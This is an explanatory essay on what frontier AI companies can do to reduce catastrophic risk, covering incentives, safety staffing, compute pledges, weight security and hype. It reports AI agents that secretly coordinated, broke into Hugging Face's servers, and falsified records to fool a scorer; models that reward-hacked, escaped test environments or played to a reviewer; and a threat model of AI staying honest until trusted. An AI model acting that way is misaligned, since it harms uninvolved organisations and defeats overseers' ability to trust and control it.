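# What frontier AI companies can do now to reduce catastrophic risk

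## What AI companies are asked to do, and why ordinary incentives fall short

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The few such companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Meta and a number of Chinese developers compete with them. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A model's capabilities are what it can do, as distinct from what it is inclined to do. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking.

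Outside critics, and lately some AI companies' own chief executives, want frontier AI companies to lower the chance of a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or people permanently losing control of AI systems. One possible cause is misuse, where someone uses a capable model to make a biological or chemical weapon or to mount a large cyberattack. The other is loss of control, where the system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people cannot stop it.

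In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Holden Karnofsky, a former philanthropist who joined Anthropic that year, described how AI might help someone start a pandemic and how people might lose control of AI. He said that even a natural pandemic can kill more people than other disasters, including wars. Most people who now plant bombs at random or shoot up schools lack the expertise to start a pandemic, but a model might supply it. He conceded that this is partly speculation, since no bioweapon has yet caused a catastrophe. On loss of control, he said an AI system with harmful aims might do best by staying helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of most things, so its developers would have no bad behaviour to find before then.

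### A release that pays the company and costs everyone else

A company has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, because one would ruin the company and could also harm its staff. These reasons are weaker than they look when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth.

Suppose a company worth $1tn can release a model that will earn it $2bn but has a 0.1% chance of doing $10tn of damage. The expected damage is 0.001 × $10tn, or $10bn. But the company cannot lose more than its own value, so its expected loss is 0.001 × $1tn, or $1bn. On average, the release makes everyone taken together, including the company, $8bn worse off, but it makes the company $1bn better off, so a board that considers only its shareholders' financial interest would approve it.

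On these figures, the release is profitable for the company until the chance of disaster passes 0.2%, but it becomes a net loss for society above 0.02%. Within that tenfold range, the company expects to profit from a bet that harms everyone else, and nobody can yet estimate such chances precisely enough to say where in the range a given model falls. This calculation leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If those gains exceeded $8bn, the release would be worth making for society even at a 0.1% chance of disaster, and some releases may well be like that. The company expects to make $1bn at that level of risk either way, so its own calculation can't show whether the release benefits society.

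Liability is the standard remedy for harm to outsiders, and some prominent people in the debate think it is enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, the former czar, wants product liability rather than government approvals to discipline the companies. Liability works well for damage that a company can pay for. If the model in the example risked $500bn of damage, the company would bear the whole expected cost and so have good reason to weigh it properly. Above $1tn there is nothing more to collect, so a claim for $10tn deters the company no more than a claim for $1tn. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Liability also requires that somebody can prove which model caused the harm, and that courts can still award damages.

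Competition further weakens the incentive for restraint. A company that withholds the model gives up the $2bn, and if a rival releases something similar a few months later, the world faces the risk anyway.

### Karnofsky's list of 2023

In February 2023, Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *What AI companies can do today to help* on his blog, Cold Takes. It was the first compact statement of what companies could do to reduce catastrophic risk, and it focused on measures beyond those that a company intent on profit would take. Karnofsky claimed that he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each measure, but he declined to name any.

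He began with alignment research, security and standards. Companies should hire well for their safety teams, give those teams power, and find ways to work with outside researchers even when that is awkward. They should protect their models better than their commercial interests require, because defences against a well-resourced state could take years to build, and if a careful company's weights are stolen, a careless one gains the same capabilities. They should also help write conditional standards, under which a company takes a specified precaution if it observes that a model has a specified capability.

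He then asked them to avoid hype and acceleration, because he thought the protective work had barely started and needed more time. Hype is publicity that draws money, talent and rivals into AI faster than people come to understand its risks. Acceleration is anything that brings more capable AI sooner.

Karnofsky thought that a company should prepare for decisions before they arise, such as whether to withhold a model that would be both very dangerous and very profitable. It could adopt a legal form that frees directors to put the public first, such as a public benefit corporation. Its leaders could work out when they would stop training more powerful models, whom they would tell, and what they would do with AI systems able to do most of what humans can. It could choose employees and investors who would accept an expensive decision, and warn them that one may come. He also favoured public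 commitments, but thought they should generally be non-binding, since nobody can foresee events in enough detail to draft binding ones.

Finally, the company has to succeed, because without money, good staff and cutting-edge models it has little influence on how things go. Karnofsky described balancing success and caution as walking a tightrope. He wrote little about success because he expected companies to pursue it without being asked.

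He was less enthusiastic about some things that companies present as public service. He did not object to rules that stop people from using a model to make pornography or misleading images, but he doubted that they do much to prevent catastrophe. He thought open release, where anyone may download the weights, was likely to feed hype and make safety standards harder to enforce. He also did not want companies to try to get governments to pay more attention to AI, though he saw some use in knowing policymakers.

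Karnofsky based these judgements on a test he applied whenever a company presented a decision as being for humanity's benefit: "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?" Making a chatbot that does not insult its users is ordinary good business, so it is poor evidence that the company would give anything up. The test identifies only a company's willingness to sacrifice, a limit Karnofsky half acknowledged in a footnote. A precaution that requires no sacrifice, such as one taken to please recruits or the press, can still reduce risk.

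Other footnotes disclose that his wife worked at Anthropic, had earlier worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. These ties have since grown closer.

### What Karnofsky has done and argued since

Later in 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, on the idea of frontier safety frameworks. These are published company policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, and most leading companies now have one. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, where his wife is president and a cofounder, and advises on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours estimated the family's stake in the company at tens, and conceivably hundreds, of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about his judgement legitimate and said he did not think people should trust him.

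In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its own framework. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Karnofsky led the work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. The change is consistent with the preference for non-binding commitments that Karnofsky had stated three years earlier, but it also suits a company in which his household holds a large stake. An outsider can't tell how much each of these explains the change.

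By 2025 he had changed his view of the companies' role and put most weight on cheap measures. A frontier company can develop cheap precautions that rivals will copy, attract staff by behaving responsibly so that rivals must do the same, and tell the world what its models do. His model was a campaign for cage-free eggs that Open Philanthropy had funded. Grocers and restaurant chains made pledges quickly because the pledges were cheap, and by his rough estimate they kept half or more of them. He had become less hopeful about unusual governance structures. He also said that risk cannot be brought to a low level without government policy, which limits what companies can achieve alone.

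This emphasis fits poorly with the test of 2023, because a precaution cheap enough for every rival to adopt is often one that a purely commercial company might adopt anyway. Critics make this argument about the training methods that made chatbots well-behaved.

Karnofsky also argued that many of the people in the AI race do not believe in the risk or do not mind it, so he rejected the common view that every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first. If everyone who shares his fears left the industry, he said, progress would slow slightly and those who remained would take up the money and much of the talent. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the heads of rival companies might be more worried than they let on. Karnofsky said he would be embarrassed if so, and astonished if it were true of Musk.

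Fourteen months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development of frontier models. Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also spoke in support, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*; Amazon did not back a slowdown. Public agreement is easy and doesn't show that these men would give up a lead, but Karnofsky's claim looks less secure than when he made it.

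### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 people lost control of AI systems on a small scale. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its servers, which was not part of their assignment. The attack began on 11 July and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

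OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given tasks with no solution by mistake, and they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, but they joined because it would help the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack started took part. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained entries that agents had falsified, all of them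 small trials. OpenAI had never put in place the check the agents were trying to deceive.

The investigators spent six days on site. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information, although METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the text flags. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they relied on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The broad course of events seems solid, but the investigation could not establish how likely a repetition is.

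This was nowhere near a catastrophe, and METR found no sign that the agents were after anything grander than a passing score. The incident bears on the incentive problem all the same. The victim was a company with no part in the test, and the main model involved was an internal one, so the danger to outsiders began well before any release. (In September OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).)

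### Disagreement over the premise

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks talk of catastrophe is irresponsible. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huang put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at "0%" and called such predictions "not grounded in science", according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He thinks existing laws on product liability and computer intrusion are sufficient, and he suspects that companies calling for a slowdown want relief from those laws, as Financial Express reported. Huang has a financial interest in the industry's growth, since Nvidia sells the chips it runs on and was worth $5.3tn at the time, but he says Nvidia's value depends on safe products.

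Sacks, who still co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and, as a venture capitalist, has an interest in technology companies, spoke of "a panic" stirred up in an election season. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that the risks can be managed and that China would race ahead during an American pause. Yet he puts the duty of care on the developers: "If you can't control it, then don't do it." His complaint is that they do not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He and Karnofsky are closer than their tone suggests on what a company owes the public, but they disagree about whether a company will meet that obligation without outside pressure.

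Much of the disagreement is about how likely disaster is. If the chance of disaster in the invented example were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the expected damage would fall to $100m against earnings of $2bn, and a sceptic who believed the lower probability would be right to approve the release. Neither Coxon's warning nor Huang's estimate of zero is based on a measurement. Huang was also responding to a claim about extinction by a particular date, whereas the incentive problem requires only a small chance of damage larger than a company can pay for.

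Others accept the danger and conclude that no company should build such systems. They argue that a list of precautions misses the point, because even a careful company adds talent, money and respectability to the race, and working there is wrong in itself. Karnofsky partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause and then demand a strong safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. But he thinks one company's withdrawal would achieve very little while its rivals carry on.

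The critics' best reply is about politics. In the comments under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his defence of Anthropic's new framework, one reader argued that companies are partly responsible for political will, and that Anthropic should say loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. Replying to a different commenter that February, Karnofsky wrote that he had seen roughly no appetite for regulation aimed at slowing AI immediately. By November, Michigan had elected a senator, Abdul El-Sayed, who called for a pause in frontier development and an agency able to order one, and Senate negotiators from both parties were discussing a power to block unsafe models, according to the partisan site Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). A pause is much less than a ban, but there was plainly more appetite for regulation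 than Karnofsky had found nine months earlier.

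## Giving safety research and security enough people, computing power and authority

Karnofsky's 2023 list began with alignment research and security, both of which take engineers and chips away from work that brings in money. For safety research, a company's leaders must decide how many people work on it, how much computing power they get, whether they can study models before release, and how much say they have over a release they consider dangerous. Getting one of these wrong can waste the rest. For example, a large team can't run its experiments without chips, and even a well-equipped team has no power to stop a release it considers dangerous if leaders are free to ignore its objections.

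### Counting the people

"Safety" covers a lot of work that any company would pay for, such as blocking spam or reducing a chatbot's wrong answers. Suppose a company reports that 400 of its 4,000 employees, or 10%, work on safety. An invented breakdown shows what those 400 people might be doing.

| Team | "Safety" staff | Working on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking spam, fraud and abusive content | 130 | 0 |
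| Making answers accurate and polite | 90 | 0 |
| Privacy and legal compliance | 50 | 0 |
| Computer security | 70 | 20 |
| Blocking help with weapons and cyberattacks | 25 | 25 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 15 | 15 |
| Alignment research | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **400** | **80** |

The share drops from 10% to 2%, although the company's first figure was true. Alignment researchers alone make up 0.5% of the staff.

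People can reasonably disagree about where some of these teams belong. For example, a model that admits what it doesn't know is both a better product and easier to supervise. One workable rule is to classify people by the harm their current project would prevent if it succeeded, and to count those who split their time as fractions. The company can list doubtful teams separately so that readers can choose whether to count them.

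How long staff stay on this work also matters. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move was a temporary part of a push that began in early April, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. The post doesn't divide the 150 among the three purposes, and reliability also benefits paying customers. Still, the push meets Karnofsky's test of sacrifice better than most announcements do, because product teams stopped developing most new features and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security.

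A backlog is a sign that a team has too few people, though no formula gives the right number. Anthropic's models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and an automatic scorer rewards success. A badly made task can teach the model to cheat the scorer (reward hacking). By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could vet them, because a person had to decide on each one its software flagged. In April it froze changes to the whole collection for about a month and found problems in over 10% of the task environments in use. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer.

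An Anthropic experiment suggests that the people who vet practice tasks belong in the right-hand column of the table above, even though their work looks like ordinary quality control and might well be placed in the second row. To test what happens without vetting, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its isolated test environment and attacked other companies' systems, and it gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

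### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem ("compute" means computing power). It described the work as additional to making ChatGPT safer and dealing with misuse, bias and disinformation, a distinction much like the one in the table above. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

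OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a problem that it expected many teams to work on, and never said how much its Superalignment team would get. The pledge covered only the computing power "secured to date", meaning by July 2023. "Over the next four years" could mean 20% each year or 20% in total.

OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a report for Fortune, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work, all of whom said it had never received close to 20%. The team got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI would not yet have broken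 its promise when it dissolved the team, because the fourth year was still to come.

Five sources said the team's shortage of chips worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. But another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Sutskever did no further work at OpenAI after Altman's return, so the team lost the only person with enough standing to win arguments about chips.

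Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members.

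Kahn's sources had lost a budget fight, and OpenAI did not answer his questions, so the account comes largely from one side. Leike also complained publicly that the team was short of computing power, but he gave no figure. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep increasing with the stakes of each new model. In the passages Kahn quoted, they neither confirmed nor denied the shortage. How much computing power the team received is unknown, but nobody has produced evidence that it was near 20%.

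Even if OpenAI had fully honoured its pledge, the amount set aside would have become a smaller share of its computing power as its capacity grew. Suppose the company had 100 units in July 2023 and set aside 20. If its capacity doubled every year, those 20 units would be 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two, 2.5% after three and 1.25% after four. If the promise meant spreading the 20 units over four years, at 5 a year, the share would end at about 0.3%. Keeping the share at 20% would have required 320 units after four years, sixteen times the fixed amount.

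A company can plan for a fixed quantity of computing power, and 20 units are enough for as many small experiments in the fourth year as in the first. But alignment researchers need to work on the newest models, and experiments on larger models use more chips.

Within days of Leike's departure, on the day of an AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI wrote that its investment in safety "will only increase over time". Altman later reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of computing resources for safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. "Safety measures" is a wider category than the alignment of superintelligent systems, so a company could meet this pledge by counting work on its current products, without giving alignment research any more computing power.

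OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also gives a figure of 20%, but with yet another meaning. OpenAI had expanded the software that watches its models for dangerous behaviour, and said this monitoring used compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. (Inference is the running of a model, as opposed to its training.) eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstated this as a fifth of a computing cluster. If a company uses 30 of its 100 units of compute for inference that it monitors, the monitoring uses about 6 units. OpenAI also promised in the post to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but gave no amount.

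Outsiders could check a company's pledge of computing power for safety if the company named the teams covered and reported their share of its total computing power each quarter. That share would be based on the chip-hours the teams used, not the amount budgeted, because executives may refuse requests to use the budget. The company could also count refused requests, an early sign of failure that can appear long before anyone resigns.

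### Access to models and authority over them

Safety researchers need access to models during training. If they see a model only after its release, they can describe a danger but are too late to prevent it. In February 2026, staff at Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the model learned these habits. If staff had had to wait for the finished model, the habits would have been established, and removing them would have taken far more than three days.

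Finding a problem is of little use if nobody has to act on it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its frontier safety framework, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The group has no veto, because OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has since added a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The post says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which does not commit OpenAI to that review.

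Companies have some reason to give the final decision to the chief executive, who answers for the whole company and can weigh a small risk against a large benefit. But chief executives also answer to investors for the launch date. A company that won't give its safety staff a veto could at least require leaders who overrule them to do so in writing and send the board a copy, so the board knows how often safety staff are overruled.

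It also matters whom the head of safety reports to. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026 as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. A merger can help, because safety staff who work beside the people training a model see it early and can change its training. Altman and Brockman argued in 2024 for "harmony of safety and capabilities". The danger is that one executive is then responsible for both speed and caution, and has to settle conflicts between them before the chief executive or the board hears about them.

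California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are one side's allegations, but a trial could reveal internal records of who overruled whom.

### Whether AI can do the research

The Superalignment team had planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and then use vast computing power to scale up its work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a modest version of that idea at Anthropic. Agents powered by the model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct faults in small, freely downloadable models, one fault at a time.

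The study covered ten faults:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief;
- jailbreaks, where a trick gets the model to obey a harmful request;
- prompt injection, where the model follows instructions hidden in the data it is handling;
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination, or claims that the source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- reward hacking;
- concealing uncertainty.

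The list includes both catastrophic risks, such as power seeking and deception, and product quality problems, such as social bias, which is serious but not catastrophic. A company's safety headcount similarly counts people working on both.

Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A second AI system read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five public benchmarks (standard tests). Methods were disqualified if they significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

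On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. A model that rises from 40 points to 70 out of 100 has closed (70 − 40) / (100 − 40), or half. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which favors methods that improve by similar amounts across tests. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%. If a method makes no progress on one of the tests, its combined score is zero.

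The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's own summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, each with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour each, running five agents for the full 48 hours cost roughly $960, excluding the cost of chips, while one researcher paid $150 an hour would earn $1,200 for eight hours.

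The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea and never saw its results, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, which a second attempt might have fixed. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so some of the margin is luck. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and better equipment, might have done better than these 28 people.

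Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead over the human researchers look larger than it was. It reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. But the human figure averages six researchers' proposals, while the agents' figure averages the best results of several runs. The summary puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20%.

Another test was closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit covering the ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Anthropic called the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. That comparison favors Sonnet's method, because Sonnet tuned its data to the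 same audit used to score the results, and the usual procedure has to address much more than ten faults.

This changes how many people a company needs to search for a remedy once somebody has defined a fault and built a good test for it. The study found that starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. But it gives no reason to cut the staff who find new faults and devise the tests. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. The message board that OpenAI's agents built before the Hugging Face attack was a failure of that sort, and half an hour of training on a small model would probably not have revealed it. Teams of agents may also introduce new faults. A study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams produced more effective but less aligned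 solutions than single agents.

Somebody also has to watch the automated researchers. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and some had tried to mislead the system that approved their code. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported, but these agents often wrote down what they were doing, and a later model may not. A company that automates this research therefore needs fewer people to try out known remedies, more people to design tests and check results, and many more chips. Breaking a promise to provide computing power does more damage at such a company than it did in 2023.

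### Help from outside researchers

Outsiders can bring skills that a company lacks, and they have less reason to overlook unwelcome findings. Anthropic said that testers from the American and British governments had "materially improved the security of our systems". In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations. One of them, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Another, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but objected that they will have less access than employees, although Altman had promised employee-level access in September.

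Six people working for four months provide the equivalent of two years of one person's work, which is a useful addition to a small team but can't replace one. Outside help also takes up staff time, because staff have to prepare the models, answer questions and decide what the visitors may publish. Sharing an unreleased model also adds risk with each partner who receives it.

### Protecting the weights, and how much protection is enough

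Companies already guard their model weights because they are worth a lot of money, but this commercial motive leads to less security than the public needs. A company would lose some customers to a thief who sold copies, but it might lose none to a foreign intelligence service that kept its copy secret. A model also loses commercial value once newer ones overtake it, but if it can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so years later. A thief can usually remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

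Security has to cover more than theft. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he wanted more work on sabotage, where someone tampers with training so that a model behaves differently when it receives a hidden signal or stays secretly loyal to one person. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists theft, sabotage and manipulation as threats to prevent. Since the summer of 2026, companies have also had to plan for their own models breaking out of the systems that hold them.

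The usual yardstick for protection comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers that a company could probably keep out:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. routine operations by the leading state agencies;
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

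Nevo and colleagues thought no company could reach the fifth level at the time. It would require completely isolated networks for training and research, and new hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it. Building these would take years and need help from national security agencies.

Tighter security would also slow daily work. RAND proposes, among other measures, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than eleven days of uninterrupted copying, which gives the company time to notice. But a researcher moving a large set of results off the same machines has to wait too. If the company also inspects devices and vets staff strictly, some talented people will prefer to work for a rival.

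Companies' own statements suggest that their security is around the middle of the scale. When Anthropic tightened its security standard in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is close to RAND's third level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's levels and recommended up to the fourth for some future models. These are aims, and only an outside audit could establish whether a company has met them.

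Anthropic's security push in April 2026 shows what moving up the scale involves. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding the weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and required internal services to verify one another's identity. It put this work ahead of everything else, including research where necessary.

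Even so, the push did not cover the places where models are tested. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by outside partners. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Meta has also disclosed that its models reached real organisations during testing, according to eWeek.

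Anthropic said that its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents, because they happened on partners' systems where someone had left internet access open by mistake, but accepted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It also attributed the incidents to the models' behaviour, saying that they would do harm to complete a narrow task and may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. Spending on security alone would therefore not have removed this cause. The company now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to isolate them, monitor them in real time and stop any run that goes outside its limits.

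OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after the Hugging Face attack, which it said brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Both companies also paused some training. In mid-August, OpenAI still had a significant number of jobs waiting for systems that met the new standard, and it was moving safety and alignment work to those systems first. OpenAI says that by November it was training its frontier models without live internet access and using teams of its strongest models to keep trying to break out.

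## Announcing and demonstrating models without hype

Safety research and better security take years, and a company's publicity may shorten the time available for them. A striking demonstration attracts investors and shows rivals what they could build. Companies use the new money to buy chips and hire researchers, so more capable models arrive sooner. A demonstration designed to impress also shows the public that AI is powerful, but teaches them little about how the system fails.

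Investors' enthusiasm matters because each generation of models has cost far more than the last. In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for Time, Amodei estimated that Claude 3, released in March 2024, had cost between $30m and $300m to train, and he expected frontier models trained that year to cost about $1bn. On that trend, the next generation would cost about $10bn. Perrigo noted that progress could stall if the models disappointed investors.

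Suppose researchers need six more years to learn how to control a certain kind of system, and companies are on course to build it in eight. If publicity brings in enough money to cut the eight years to five, companies will build the system a year before researchers can control it. But if some of the money goes to safety research and cuts the six years to four, researchers will still finish a year before the system is built. The argument against hype therefore depends on publicity speeding up capabilities more than protective work. That seems likely, because investors mostly pay for products, and money can do little to speed up work such as agreeing on standards.

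### Karnofsky's default, and his doubts about it

In a February 2023 Cold Takes post, Karnofsky proposed a default: "The fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better." He accepted that companies need some attention to recruit staff and raise money.

Some people told him it was too late, because ChatGPT had already set off a boom. He replied that people move on quickly once a media cycle ends, that AI still couldn't do many things, and that investment could still grow a lot. He was right about investment. Anthropic had raised a little over $7bn by mid-2024, and its stock market listing in late 2026 raised $81.3bn, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* But the objection is stronger now, because people investing that much don't need another demonstration to notice AI.

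Others told Karnofsky that hype helps society understand what is coming, but he thought it gave people a skewed picture. In his view, people easily grasp that AI is powerful and frightening, and many conclude that people like them should build it. The risks are harder to understand, and he expected companies to correct visible misbehaviour in ways that only seemed to solve the problem. He also doubted that society could adapt to dangers as they appeared if AI changed things very quickly.

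He acknowledged reasons to want powerful AI sooner. The balance of power between countries might be better now than it will be later. There will also be more chips later, so a system invented then could run in far more copies at once, leaving people less time to react. He still preferred delay, partly because he saw at least a 10% chance of world-transforming AI within ten years. He called this his "best guess" and said the case was not clear-cut.

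### ChatGPT and the Claude that Anthropic held back

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the best available test of this argument. According to Perrigo, it set off a frenzy of hype and investment that reshaped the technology industry, much as the argument predicts. But it also alerted regulators to the possibility of catastrophe. In July 2023, Amodei told American senators that systems able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025.

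The boom also funded safety research. Anthropic grew from about 50 people in 2022 to about 500 in 2024 and 5,300 by its listing. But it also became a stronger competitor, and by some measures Claude 3 was the most capable public model when it came out. ChatGPT's release is good evidence that a striking product quickly attracts money and rivals. It is far weaker evidence of how much publicity sped up the development of dangerous systems, because other companies already had similar models and one might soon have released its own.

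Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company said it generally did not publish research that improves capabilities and was careful about demonstrations. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, later told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude by about six months, partly because it was unsure how safe the model was and partly to avoid starting a race. He again cited fear of an arms race on a podcast in 2026, NDTV reported.

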